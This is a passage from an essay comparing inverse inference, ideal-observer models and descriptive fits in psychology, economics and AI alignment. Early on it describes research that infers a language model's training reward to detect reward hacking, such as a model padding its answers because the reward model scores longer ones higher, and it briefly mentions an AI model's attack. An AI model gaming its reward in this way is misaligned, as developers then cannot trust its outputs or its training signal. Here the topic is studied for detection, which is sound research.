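where $x$ is the prompt and $\tau$ is the response. If training made one response four times as likely and left another unchanged, the first must have a reward higher by $\beta \log 4$. Beigi and colleagues estimate this reward from samples. They give a neural network one response from the trained model and several from the original, and train it to pick out the trained model's response.

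The formula is the log-probability reward again, except that it measures the change from the original model. It would fit any change in behaviour perfectly, even one caused by a bug in the training code. Only a comparison with the actual training reward could show that the inference was wrong, and the correlation between the two was at least 0.89 in every configuration tested. When new models were trained on the inferred rewards, judges preferred their responses to those of the originally trained models 48% to 52% of the time.

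Beigi and colleagues want to use inferred rewards to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training reward, for example by writing longer answers because the reward model scores them higher. They break the inferred reward into features and look for those that contribute an unusually large amount to the scores of known examples of hacking. These features distinguished hacked responses with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple thresholds on the training reward. However, the method starts from examples of a hack, so it may miss hacks that nobody has noticed.

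The training reward is also an imperfect standard for checking an inferred objective. A model may not have learned to pursue the reward its developers used, in which case a correct inference would disagree with that reward. Joselowitz and colleagues encountered this problem with a poorly trained version of their smaller model. The inferred reward was only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, and retraining with it increased toxicity to 16.5%. They interpret this as a sign that the original training had gone badly, which is plausible because they knew it had. An auditor who saw only the low accuracy could not tell whether the training or the inference had failed.

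These studies also avoid most of the difficulties that arise with people. Bou and colleagues, for instance, treated each 20-token continuation (tokens are words or pieces of words) as a single decision, so they didn't need to know the model's discount factor or what it expected to happen next. But an AI agent that works on a task for hours has to plan ahead and act on beliefs about its situation. A reward inferred from short responses could not have shown whether Mythos 5's attack came from its beliefs or its goals.

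## Comparing the result with assumed optimality and with descriptive fits

Inferring an objective may be unnecessary even if the result passes all of these tests, because a simpler method might have answered the researcher's question. For the bean-bag throws, the two simpler methods are comparing them with an ideal observer's throws and fitting a curve to them.

### Three models of the same throws

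The thrower from earlier expects targets around 1.5 metres away and minds effort, with $k = 0.2$. The prior belief and the visual noise both have a width of 0.2, and the throws scatter with a width of 0.1. Suppose the targets do lie around 1.5 metres away, but with a width of 0.4, so they vary twice as much as the thrower expects. The researcher records many throws at this one level of visual noise.

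An ideal observer with the same eyesight and arm would know how much the targets vary, so it would trust its eyes more than the thrower does. On logarithmic scales, its throws would follow a line with a slope of 0.8, whereas the thrower's slope is 0.5. A researcher who knows how well the thrower sees can calculate the slope of 0.8 before collecting any throws.

A researcher who only wants to describe the throws can fit a straight line to the logarithms of the distances. The inverse model can't fit the typical throws any better, because its predictions also lie on a straight line. It has more parameters, so a formal comparison that penalises extra parameters would favour the line.

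The difference appears when the thrower's vision improves. The inverse model predicts that halving the visual noise from 0.2 to 0.1 will raise the slope from 0.5 to 0.8. The researcher can predict this without knowing what distance the thrower expects or how much they mind effort. The line alone doesn't predict any particular change. The table shows the typical landing points.

| Model | Blurry vision, target at 1 m | Blurry vision, target at 3 m | Sharp vision, target at 1 m | Sharp vision, target at 3 m |
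|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1.09 m | 2.61 m | 1.01 m | 2.85 m |
| Line fitted to the blurry throws, assuming no change | 1.02 m | 1.76 m | 1.02 m | 1.76 m |
| Inverse model, if the thrower expects 1.5 m and minds effort | 1.02 m | 1.76 m | 0.89 m | 2.15 m |
| Inverse model, if the thrower expects 1.042 m and doesn't mind effort | 1.02 m | 1.76 m | 1.00 m | 2.40 m |

The inverse model has two rows because throws at a single noise level can't distinguish a low expectation from a dislike of effort. The rows give the same new slope, but their distances differ by about 10%. The inverse model therefore predicts the slope firmly and the distances only roughly, and even the slope prediction assumes that the thrower notices their vision has improved. Once the researcher has recorded some throws with sharp vision, a second fitted line will describe them just as well, and the inverse model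 will again be useful only for untested conditions.

The ideal observer predicts this thrower's behaviour badly, but it provides a measure of performance that the other two models lack. Its typical miss (the root mean square) would be 36 cm, compared with 58 cm for the thrower. Under the inverse model alone, none of the thrower's behaviour counts as a mistake.

The ideal observer and the inverse model are more informative together. If the researcher has used a second noise level to establish that this thrower dislikes effort, they can calculate how someone with the same dislike but accurate beliefs would throw. That person would typically miss by 46 cm. Teaching the thrower how much the targets vary could therefore reduce the typical miss from 58 to 46 cm, but probably no further, because the remaining 10 cm come from preferring shorter throws.

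### Giving up a fixed optimum

Psychologists have compared people with ideal observers for decades, and some have concluded that perception is close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed the evidence against this conclusion and found departures from the optimum in eight kinds of perceptual task. They defined the optimum as the performance of an ideal observer with bell-shaped sensory noise.

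Averaging over people can hide these departures, because opposite biases can cancel out and make the group look nearly optimal. In one data set that Rahnev and Denison reanalysed, 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. An unbiased observer would give both answers about equally often. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the participant significantly favoured one answer, and the biases were fairly stable from day to day.

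Rahnev and Denison argue that researchers should stop asking in general terms whether people are suboptimal. A person who seems to choose badly may be saving time or energy, or avoiding boredom. If we judge people by the experimenter's probabilities and rewards, we count habits that serve them well in ordinary life as errors. But someone who closes their eyes and answers at random would count as optimal if we used only their own probabilities and rewards, since without any visual information no answer is better than another.

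Inverse inference applies this last standard, so the example illustrates a risk of the method. An inverse model would represent the person with closed eyes as a good decision-maker with terrible eyesight. A separate eyesight test would reveal this mistake, which would not be visible from the model's fit.

Rahnev and Denison propose that researchers instead build "observer models", which specify the sensory noise, prior belief, cost and decision rule. Researchers treat all four as hypotheses, compare the optimal rule with plausible alternatives, and test the model's predictions in new experiments. Their example is the finding that slow-moving objects seem even slower at low contrast. One explanation is that the visual system has a prior belief that objects move slowly, and relies on it more when the visual signal is less reliable. Other researchers then tested this idea at higher speeds and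 found that fast objects at low contrast can seem to move faster than they do, which a general prior for slowness doesn't predict.

The main difference from inverse inference is that the decision rule is also open to question. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* describes how to test it by fitting every combination of several rules and several sources of noise. This can distinguish a person who uses the wrong rule from one who uses the right rule but calculates imprecisely. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments in which people chose among several options, and concludes that most of the information available to the senses is lost before the decision. A researcher who assumed that people use this information optimally would probably have attributed the loss to poor vision.

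Twenty-seven commentaries accompanied the review, and several defended optimality. Guido Cicchini and David Burr discussed why people's answers drift towards their previous ones. This drift is an error in a laboratory where successive trials are unrelated, but they argued that it is optimal when what someone saw a moment ago helps them interpret what they see now, as it usually does outside the laboratory. Andrew Howes and Richard Lewis objected that observer models are too flexible if researchers may choose the decision rule freely. Alan Stocker argued that assuming optimality lets researchers make quantitative predictions before running an experiment.

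Rahnev and Denison accept that assuming optimality can be a fruitful way to generate hypotheses. But they point out that it can't provide evidence of optimality, because some combination of noise, beliefs and costs always makes the behaviour optimal. They also deny that the assumption makes predictions on its own. For instance, another commentary showed that the optimal behaviour in a task depends on whether there is also noise in the decision itself.

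Stocker's argument still seems right about the ideal observer, and it identifies something that inverse inference gives up, the ability to make a definite prediction before seeing any data. For the bean-bag throws, the ideal observer's slope is 0.8, and a slope of 0.5 is enough to reject it. If the researcher doesn't know how wide the thrower's prior belief is, the inverse model is consistent with any slope between 0 and 1. It predicts something definite about the next condition only after the researcher has observed one.

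Inferring what each person was optimising also removes a common standard for comparing people. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* used such a standard to compare autistic and non-autistic people. When one answer is correct more often than the other, an optimal observer should lean towards it, especially when the visual evidence is weak. The researchers calculated how far each participant should lean, given how well that person could see, and subtracted how far they actually leaned. People departed further from the optimum as the evidence got weaker, but the size of the departure did not appear to differ between the groups, and the data favoured "no difference" by about 14 to 1. If the researchers had instead inferred each participant's beliefs and cost function, everyone might have looked optimal, and there would have been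 no single measure of error to compare.

### A steering rule and an optimal controller

Comparing the inverse model with a straight line through the throws is a weak test, because nobody thinks of the line as a theory of throwing. Some descriptive models are serious theories, such as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which describes learning as moving an estimate some fraction of the way towards each new outcome. Researchers often fit this fraction to behaviour without asking whether it is the best one. But for a task in which people learn which of two options gives a reward more often, *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimal Bayesian learning is itself a Rescorla–Wagner rule, with a fraction that changes over time.

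For example, someone who starts out thinking that every payoff rate is equally likely should move their estimate a third of the way towards the first outcome, a quarter of the way towards the second and a fifth of the way towards the third. A researcher could present these numbers as a description of how people learn or as the optimal solution, and no sequence of outcomes would distinguish the two. Changing what the learner believes could distinguish them. If told that the payoff rates have just changed, a Bayesian learner should start giving new outcomes more weight again, but the descriptive rule doesn't require this.

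In research on how people walk towards a moving target, the leading descriptive theory is the constant bearing angle strategy. If the direction from you to the target stays constant as you approach, you are on a collision course. The strategy therefore tells the walker to turn in whatever way stops that direction from changing:

$$u = -b\,\dot\phi + c\,\dot\psi\,(d+1)$$

Here $u$ is the change in the walker's turning rate, $\dot\phi$ is their current turning rate, $\dot\psi$ is how fast the target's direction is changing, and $d$ is the distance to the target. The constant $b$ damps the turning and $c$ sets how strongly the walker reacts. The rule uses only what the walker can see at that moment.

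Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, compared this rule with an optimal controller in simulations of an existing experiment. The target starts 3 metres from the walker and moves at 0.6 metres per second, while the walker moves at 1.29. The controller continually updates its belief about where everything is, and steers to minimise its final squared distance from the target plus a penalty for steering.

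They fitted each model to average paths simulated from the other, and the fit was close in both directions. They also simulated controllers whose steering penalties ranged over a factor of a thousand, fitted the steering rule to each path, simulated new paths from the fitted rules, and then fitted the controller to those new paths. The recovered penalties closely matched the original ones, so the rule's two constants had evidently preserved the information about the penalty, although neither constant represents a penalty.

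Inverse inference can therefore mislead, because it will still produce an estimate of how much a simulated walker minds steering when that walker follows the steering rule and has no goal.

Straub and Rothkopf then added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds and realistic amounts of noise in vision and movement. They counted an attempt as successful if the walker ended within 75 cm of the target, about an arm's length. The controller succeeded at least 75% of the time at every level of noise they tried. The steering rule began to fail after even a slight increase in noise, and the longer delay made this worse. Because people intercept targets reliably, Straub and Rothkopf conclude that people probably use some form of internal model.

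This is a good argument against the simplest version of the steering rule, which reacts directly to each noisy, delayed glimpse. It is weaker evidence that people compute an optimal path, because many possibilities lie between a controller with an accurate model of its own delay and a rule with no memory. For example, a walker might smooth out what they see over the last second and then apply the same steering rule. The study had no new participants, and Straub and Rothkopf call for experiments to test its implications. They suggest examining how much people's paths vary from one attempt to the next, which researchers usually average away.

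### Predicting the effect of an untried policy

Economists make a similar distinction between structural models, which infer preferences, and reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without inferring them. A reduced-form model can predict the effects of some changes. If a commuter's motorway has charged many tolls over the years, a researcher can plot how often the commuter used it at each price and read off the likely effect of a new toll. But if there has never been a toll, the plot has only one point. The structural model from earlier could still predict the effect of a toll, because it treats a toll like any other cost.

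The Danish tax on new cars is a real example of a plot with little more than one point, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used a structural model. (Rawat and Rust summarise this study, which Rust co-wrote.) Because the tax also affects the used-car market, the model has to find prices at which people are willing to own the existing cars.

Their prediction that most citizens would gain from a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax relies on inferred preferences. Given enough past variation, a descriptive model might predict how many cars people would buy and how much tax they would pay, but not whether they would be better off, because that depends on how much they value what they buy. This is in principle a strong advantage of the structural model, but simulating the model can't confirm its assumptions, and the lack of past variation that rules out the reduced-form approach also makes the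 structural one difficult to check.

### Prediction on a large scale

So far, the descriptive models have done well only in conditions similar to those they were fitted to. A model fitted to enough different conditions may do much better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments, each described in ordinary English. The data included more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

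Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and compared Centaur with 14 established models, each designed for a particular kind of task. Centaur predicted the choices better in every experiment but one. On average, it gave the response that a participant actually made a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.)

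Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. In one, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs. The training data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Centaur gave people's actual choices an average probability of 66%. A specialised model fitted to a two-option task gave them 38%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. So the specialised model, which had psychologically meaningful parameters, transferred worse to the new condition than Centaur, which had none.

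The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models, though. Binz and colleagues fitted each of them with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur received each participant's earlier choices in the session and could adjust its predictions to that person. Inverse models, in contrast, usually estimate beliefs and costs separately for each participant. A fairer comparison would let each specialised model use the participant's earlier choices too.

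Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a model that people can understand. In one experiment, participants picked one of two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated it positively. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule predicted the choices less well than Centaur did. Among the choices that only Centaur predicted well, the researchers found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model fitted about as well as Centaur. Because they revised the model after looking at these participants' choices, new participants would provide a better test. The method still seems useful, and a researcher could use it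 to find out where an inverse model is missing something.

Critics have questioned whether we can learn anything about the mind from Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a path towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanisms, and that the same approach could model data from any source, including non-human ones. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games much better than those of an artificial agent (64% against 35% correct). This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it doesn't answer the criticism, since one could train a similar model on the artificial agent's choices.

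The two-step task is a more concrete example of what is missing. Psychologists use it to distinguish people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was recently rewarded. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the task on its own, it produced both kinds of behaviour and mixtures of the two, as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats planning as the optimal strategy in this task and repeating rewarded choices as an error, and points out that the task is meant to identify the processes behind people's choices. A person might fail to plan because they have misunderstood how the task works or because planning is tiring. An inverse model could at least represent these as different explanations, and researchers could use it to choose an experiment that separates them, such as explaining the task again.

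### Data that reflect where they came from

A descriptive model fitted to a large data set can also learn patterns that hold only in that data set. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) examined this with two collections of choices between gambles. One, choices13k, contains over 13,000 problems that people answered online. The other contains 150 problems from laboratory experiments with 446 participants.

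Thomas and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the proportion of people who would choose each gamble, then tested each network on the other data set. The figures below are typical errors (root mean squares) in percentage points.

| Network | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Trained on online choices | 14 | 11 |
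| Trained on laboratory choices, with added decision noise | 12 | 12 |

If the online network had learned how people choose in general, it should have done well on the much smaller laboratory set. Online and laboratory participants seemed to differ most when one gamble was clearly better. For example, gamble A might pay $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, while gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. For any amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more. In 95% of such problems, laboratory participants chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time, while online participants chose it 62% to 97% of the time.

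Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were choosing more carelessly. They added two parameters to the laboratory network: a proportion of people who guess, and a factor that makes everyone else's choices less decisive. The best fit had 28% of people guessing and multiplied the log-odds of the others' choices by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble, the adjusted model predicts 76%. The adjusted model closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory and online networks in predicting the online choices. It predicted the laboratory choices less well than the original laboratory network did, as one would expect if the extra noise comes from the online setting and not from people in general.

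The result shows that a small amount of theory can explain much of what a flexible network had learned. It doesn't prove that 28% of the online participants were guessing, because other kinds of noise might produce similar choices. The same caution applies to inverse models, since a researcher who fitted utilities to the online choices without allowing for guessing might conclude that many people don't much mind getting a worse gamble.

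### Direct contests

The best way to settle how much inverse models add would be to have them and good descriptive models predict the same new behaviour, with equal access to each person's earlier choices. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) report a related comparison in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*. They studied 400 older adults in Hong Kong who took a test for cognitive impairment by describing how they would walk around a supermarket and buy ingredients for a dish.

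The inverse model assumes that everyone has the same reward, and solves the soft Bellman equation once to find the value of each move. For each person, it then infers how strongly their choices depend on these values and how much effort they put into speaking, measured by things like pauses and word count. A long pause counts for less if the person was describing a long route.

Kang and colleagues first simulated two groups of participants whose underlying parameters differed but whose summary measures, such as total speaking time, matched. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the groups, the summary measures scored 0.50 and the inverse model scored 0.996. The model can therefore use information that the summaries discard, but the comparison favoured it, because the researchers generated the data from that model and deliberately made the summaries uninformative.

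The results for real participants are more relevant. Kang and colleagues tried to distinguish people with cognitive impairment from those without it, using clinical scores, 14 summaries of the route or features from language models. Adding the inferred parameters improved the classification in every case. So the inverse model added information that the descriptive measures had missed, though it supplemented those measures rather than replacing them. The comparison was also about diagnosis, so it doesn't show which model would better predict where someone will walk next. And it doesn't show that inferring people's goals would have helped, because the reward was fixed in advance.

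### Choosing between the approaches

The amount of computation depends mostly on how many times a researcher has to solve the decision problem. An ideal observer model needs one solution per condition, whereas inverse inference needs one for every candidate set of beliefs and costs. A descriptive fit doesn't require solving the decision problem at all. Training Centaur took about five days on one graphics processor, not counting the far greater computation used to train Llama beforehand.

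| | Assumed optimality | Descriptive fit | Inverse inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | The statistics of the task and the limits of the person's senses; behaviour only to test the prediction | From a few dozen throws for a line to 10 million choices for Centaur | Dozens of throws per person in a simple task, and usually several conditions if beliefs and costs are both unknown |
| Computing cost | One solution per condition | Almost nothing for a line, days for Centaur | A solution for every candidate, or a network trained to replace the search |
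| Prediction in observed conditions | Poor for anyone with other beliefs or costs | Usually the most accurate, given enough data | No better than a well-chosen descriptive fit, and worse if the model is wrong |
| Prediction in new conditions | Definite, and available before any data | Unreliable unless the training data include similar conditions | Potentially good, if the model is right and the person's objective stays the same |
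| Explanation | Shows what the best response would be and how far people fall short | Summarises regularities without giving reasons for them | Offers beliefs and goals as reasons, which need support from other evidence |

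## Whether an inferred objective says what someone ought to do

An inverse model can explain why someone acted as they did without showing whether they acted well. Straub and colleagues claim that inverse methods reconcile normative and descriptive models, and whether this claim holds depends on what "normative" means.

Oaksford (2014) explains in *Normativity, interpretation, and Bayesian models* that the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans distinguish directive from evaluative normativity. In the directive sense, a normative model gives the best means to an end, and supports advice such as "if you want to hit the target, aim here". In the evaluative sense, it sets a standard for judging conduct, so anyone who aims elsewhere has made a mistake. Elqayam and Evans want theories of reasoning to do without the evaluative kind.

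A model fitted to someone's throws is still normative in the directive sense, because it gives the best throws for a person with the inferred beliefs and costs. It no longer seems normative in the evaluative sense. The researcher chose those beliefs and costs to make the recorded throws the best ones, so only a random slip can count as a mistake.

### Why some psychologists want a standard from outside

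In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Jonathan Baron (2012) thinks the main function of normative models is evaluation. He describes a field that tries to improve people's decisions and so needs a standard for good ones. Normative models set that standard, descriptive models explain why people depart from it, and prescriptive models are designs for improvement, such as making a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan. The standard therefore needs a justification that doesn't rest on what people do. If researchers derive it from behaviour by assuming that people are rational, they will probably conclude that people are rational and need no help. Baron suggests that economists did this until fairly recently.

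Some of Baron's standards don't depend on anyone's goals. For example, a person who gives one competitor a 60% chance of winning and another a 70% chance has contradicted themselves. But Baron accepts that for most decisions the right answer depends on the decision-maker's values, so an adviser has to measure these first. The adviser could use inverse inference to measure some of them, as long as they don't then use the result to judge the behaviour it came from. For instance, they could infer someone's attitude to risk from simple bets and use it to assess their choice of pension.

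Keith Stanovich gives a related warning in *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), a debate among psychologists and other researchers. He calls theorists "Panglossian" if they try to explain away every gap between what people do and what they should do. They can attribute an apparent error to a lapse of attention, the limits of the brain, the experimenter's choice of the wrong standard, or the participant's different understanding of the problem. Daniel Kahneman compared these explanations to a defence lawyer's excuses: "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". Each is sometimes right, but a theorist who can choose freely among them never has to admit that a person made an error. An inverse model that can adjust both beliefs and costs has two of these explanations built in.

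Stanovich wants principled limits on such explanations, and people's views of their own choices are one source of those limits. Most participants who break a rule of rational choice in an experiment endorse the rule when someone explains it to them. People whose choices changed with the wording of a question often agree that the wording should not have mattered. It would be odd to infer that a person's objective includes a taste for certain wordings if the person rejects that taste.

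Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) tested this more directly. They gave people an incentive to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the axiom. This is good evidence that they regarded the original choices as mistakes, although *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". Some participants may have just deferred to the experimenter.

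### Rationality relative to a person's own goals

Defenders of inverse inference can reply that there is no standard of rationality apart from an agent's goals. Even the rules of probability can be justified by a goal. Suppose that the person who gave the two competitors chances of 60% and 70% will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first wins, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the second wins. If they buy both, they spend $1.30 and get back at most $1. Obeying the rules of probability prevents bets that are certain to lose, so someone who wants to avoid such bets should obey the rules. Oaksford argues that practically everyone wants this, so we can leave out the condition and simply call a person who breaks the rules irrational.

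He also draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can't work out what other people believe and want without assuming that they share our standards of rationality. Inverse inference seems to be a formal version of this. But Davidson's principle requires only "enough rationality" to make sense of people, so we can understand someone while thinking that they have made a mistake. Many inverse models instead assume that people choose as well as they can.

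Even if goals are up to the agent, we can still criticise an agent for being incoherent. In the same debate as Stanovich, Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford distinguish explanations based on an outside standard, as in an ideal observer model, from explanations based on coherence among an agent's own beliefs, preferences and actions. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. No model that gives each drink a fixed value can fit this cycle, so an inverse model could reveal the incoherence. However, the researcher could still count the choices as rational by letting the value of coffee depend on what else is available. The choices can fail a test of coherence only if the researcher limits such dependence in advance.

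Inverse modellers can better answer Baron by fixing the objective on independent grounds and inferring only how people depart from it, as with the hospital that sets its own standard for its doctors. They can then use the fitted model to show that people fell short and to suggest why.

This works well when the objective is uncontroversial. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) give the example of energy companies that sell exactly the same product at different tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it seems safe to call this a mistake. They contrast it with an experiment in which students' median valuation of a coffee mug was $7.12 when they already owned it, but $3.12 when they were choosing between the mug and money. The difference seems irrational, but we have no independent ranking with which to judge which valuation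 is wrong.

### A person who says she wants to save

Suppose Nadia tells a financial adviser that she wants to save $200 of her pay each month, but spends it every payday. The spending is worth 100 units to her. If she saved the money at 4% interest, it would grow to about $650 in thirty years. Here are three explanations of why she spends it:

- **Preference.** She knows how much she would have, but doesn't much care about being richer in thirty years. Saving is worth 80 units to her, and she told the adviser what she thought a sensible person would say.
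- **Mistaken belief.** The $650 would be worth 120 units to her. She forgets that interest earns interest, so she expects only $440, which would be worth about 80.
- **Failure of self-control.** She expects $650 and values it at 120. But whenever she can have something immediately, she gives everything later only two thirds of its usual weight, so on payday saving feels worth 80.

On payday, she compares 100 with about 80 in every case. A record of her paydays therefore can't distinguish the explanations, and an inverse model that assumes accurate beliefs and perfect self-control will infer the preference. The right help is different in each case:

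| Explanation | If the adviser explains compound interest | If she can arrange an automatic transfer a month ahead | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | She still spends | She declines | Leave her alone |
| Mistaken belief | She starts saving | She declines, until she understands the interest | Correct the mistake |
| Failure of self-control | She still spends on payday | She accepts | Offer the transfer |

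(A month ahead, both spending and saving lie in the future. If self-control is the problem, both get two thirds of their usual weight, so she compares 67 with 80 and chooses to save.)

She would lose 20 units a month if the adviser forced her to save and the preference explanation was correct, and she would lose the same amount by spending if the adviser left her alone and one of the other explanations was correct. Her statement that she wants to save is some evidence against the preference explanation, but the adviser would learn more by explaining the interest and then offering the transfer.

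### The dispute in welfare economics

Economists who assess policies have traditionally assumed that people are better off with whatever they would choose for themselves. This assumption doesn't determine what is best for Nadia if she chooses to save when asked in advance but to spend when payday comes.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to respect choices without asking why people make them. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. By this criterion, neither saving nor spending is better for Nadia. They discuss conflicts of this kind, where some would trust the choice made in advance, because it is made away from temptation, and others would trust the later one, because we fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot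 resolve that controversy". Asking Nadia which of her choices to respect wouldn't help either, because she would have to answer in advance, which is one of the two points of view in dispute.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can leave a great deal undecided. Suppose a person gives everything after today 95% of its usual weight. One plan is unambiguously better than another only if it is still better when its later benefits lose a further 5% for every day of delay and the other plan's lose 5% only once. A benefit that the first plan delivers a year from now then shrinks to less than a hundred-millionth of its value. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with such short periods the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement.

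To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel propose ignoring choices made in "suspect" situations, where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. This is a mistake because they would choose differently if they were paying attention. If Nadia misunderstands compound interest, her payday choices are suspect in the same way, and the adviser should go by what she chooses once she understands it. But if she understands everything and still gives in, this argument gives no reason to disregard either choice. The adviser would need evidence that something had gone wrong in her thinking on payday, such as the neuroscience evidence that Bernheim and Rangel use to discount drug users' choices around cues associated with the drug.

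Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, more ambitiously try to infer preferences and mistakes together. Suppose a fair coin has just landed on heads six times, and a woman can bet on the next flip. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she has a 45% chance of winning $1. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she has a 55% chance of winning $1. Assuming she only wants to win the dollar, if she bets on tails she must think tails has more than a 55% chance of coming up, apparently because she believes it is "due".

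Knowing about this mistake makes her other choices more informative. If she asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, we can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she chose them for the outcome she thinks more likely. If we had assumed that she was rational and enjoyed betting on a change, we could not have inferred which berries she liked.

The method assumes that her desire for money doesn't depend on the coin. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that everyone has to make assumptions that choices can't verify. Even a perfectly rational person who always chooses cake over a painful death might in principle prefer the death if someone else imposed it. Nobody believes this, but the person's own choices between the two couldn't disprove it.

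A harder problem is that a bet can reveal a mistake without revealing its cause. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetics and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labour. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide, or she may have given in to an impulse, in which case she would have been better off committing herself to her original plan. Similarly, if Nadia bets a dollar that she will save and then spends, she may lack self-control, or she may have failed to foresee how much she would need the money. If she isn't sure what she will do, the bet might not be a mistake, because she could be using it to give herself a reason to save. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can look for further predictions that distinguish such explanations, as they do with other theories.

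Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always an underlying objective to infer. They use "preference purification" to mean trying to work out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. In their view, this assumes that every person contains an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Psychologists have no theory of this agent, and economists take its rationality for granted.

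They imagine a man called Joe who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but he may still have no reason to rank one above the other overall. If so, he could take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error. Removing all of Joe's mistakes would not necessarily reveal a preference, because he might not have one.

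This is a strong objection to assuming that purified preferences always exist. It has less force against Bernheim and Rangel, who accept that some comparisons will remain ambiguous, and it doesn't apply to clear cases such as the energy tariffs or Nadia's arithmetic. It matters more for her self-control. Perfect willpower would let her carry out any plan, but it wouldn't determine how much a comfortable old age is worth compared with holidays now. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to "structural rationality", which doesn't require an inner agent. If this means that a person's preferences should be consistent, it seems a reasonable ideal, but there may be several ways to make them so. The students could become consistent by always valuing the mug at $3.12 or always at $7.12.

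An inverse model with a biased planner has the structure that Infante and colleagues criticise, with the reward function as the inner agent and the planner as the shell. This is harmless if the researcher only wants to predict behaviour and treats the reward as a convenient summary. But an adviser who acts on the reward needs it to represent something the person cares about.

### Learning what people want from what they do

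AI systems that are meant to help people face the adviser's problem on a much larger scale. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Even this "easy" version was unsolved. (Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, two years later, showed why the table alone could never be enough.)

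Christiano mainly argues that greater accuracy stops helping beyond a certain point. A perfect model of Nadia would predict that she spends her money, and a system that copied it would spend the money too. To do better, the system needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this model of errors "the main affair", though researchers usually treat it as a detail. He expects describing how people depart from their goals to be as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. A simple model of errors may be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but he doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company.

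Many developers now train language models on people's judgements of which response is better, rather than on records of their actions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that these methods still use preferences in place of values and rely on the economists' theory of revealed preference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises such training for treating all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people considered whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training combined their feedback into a single reward.

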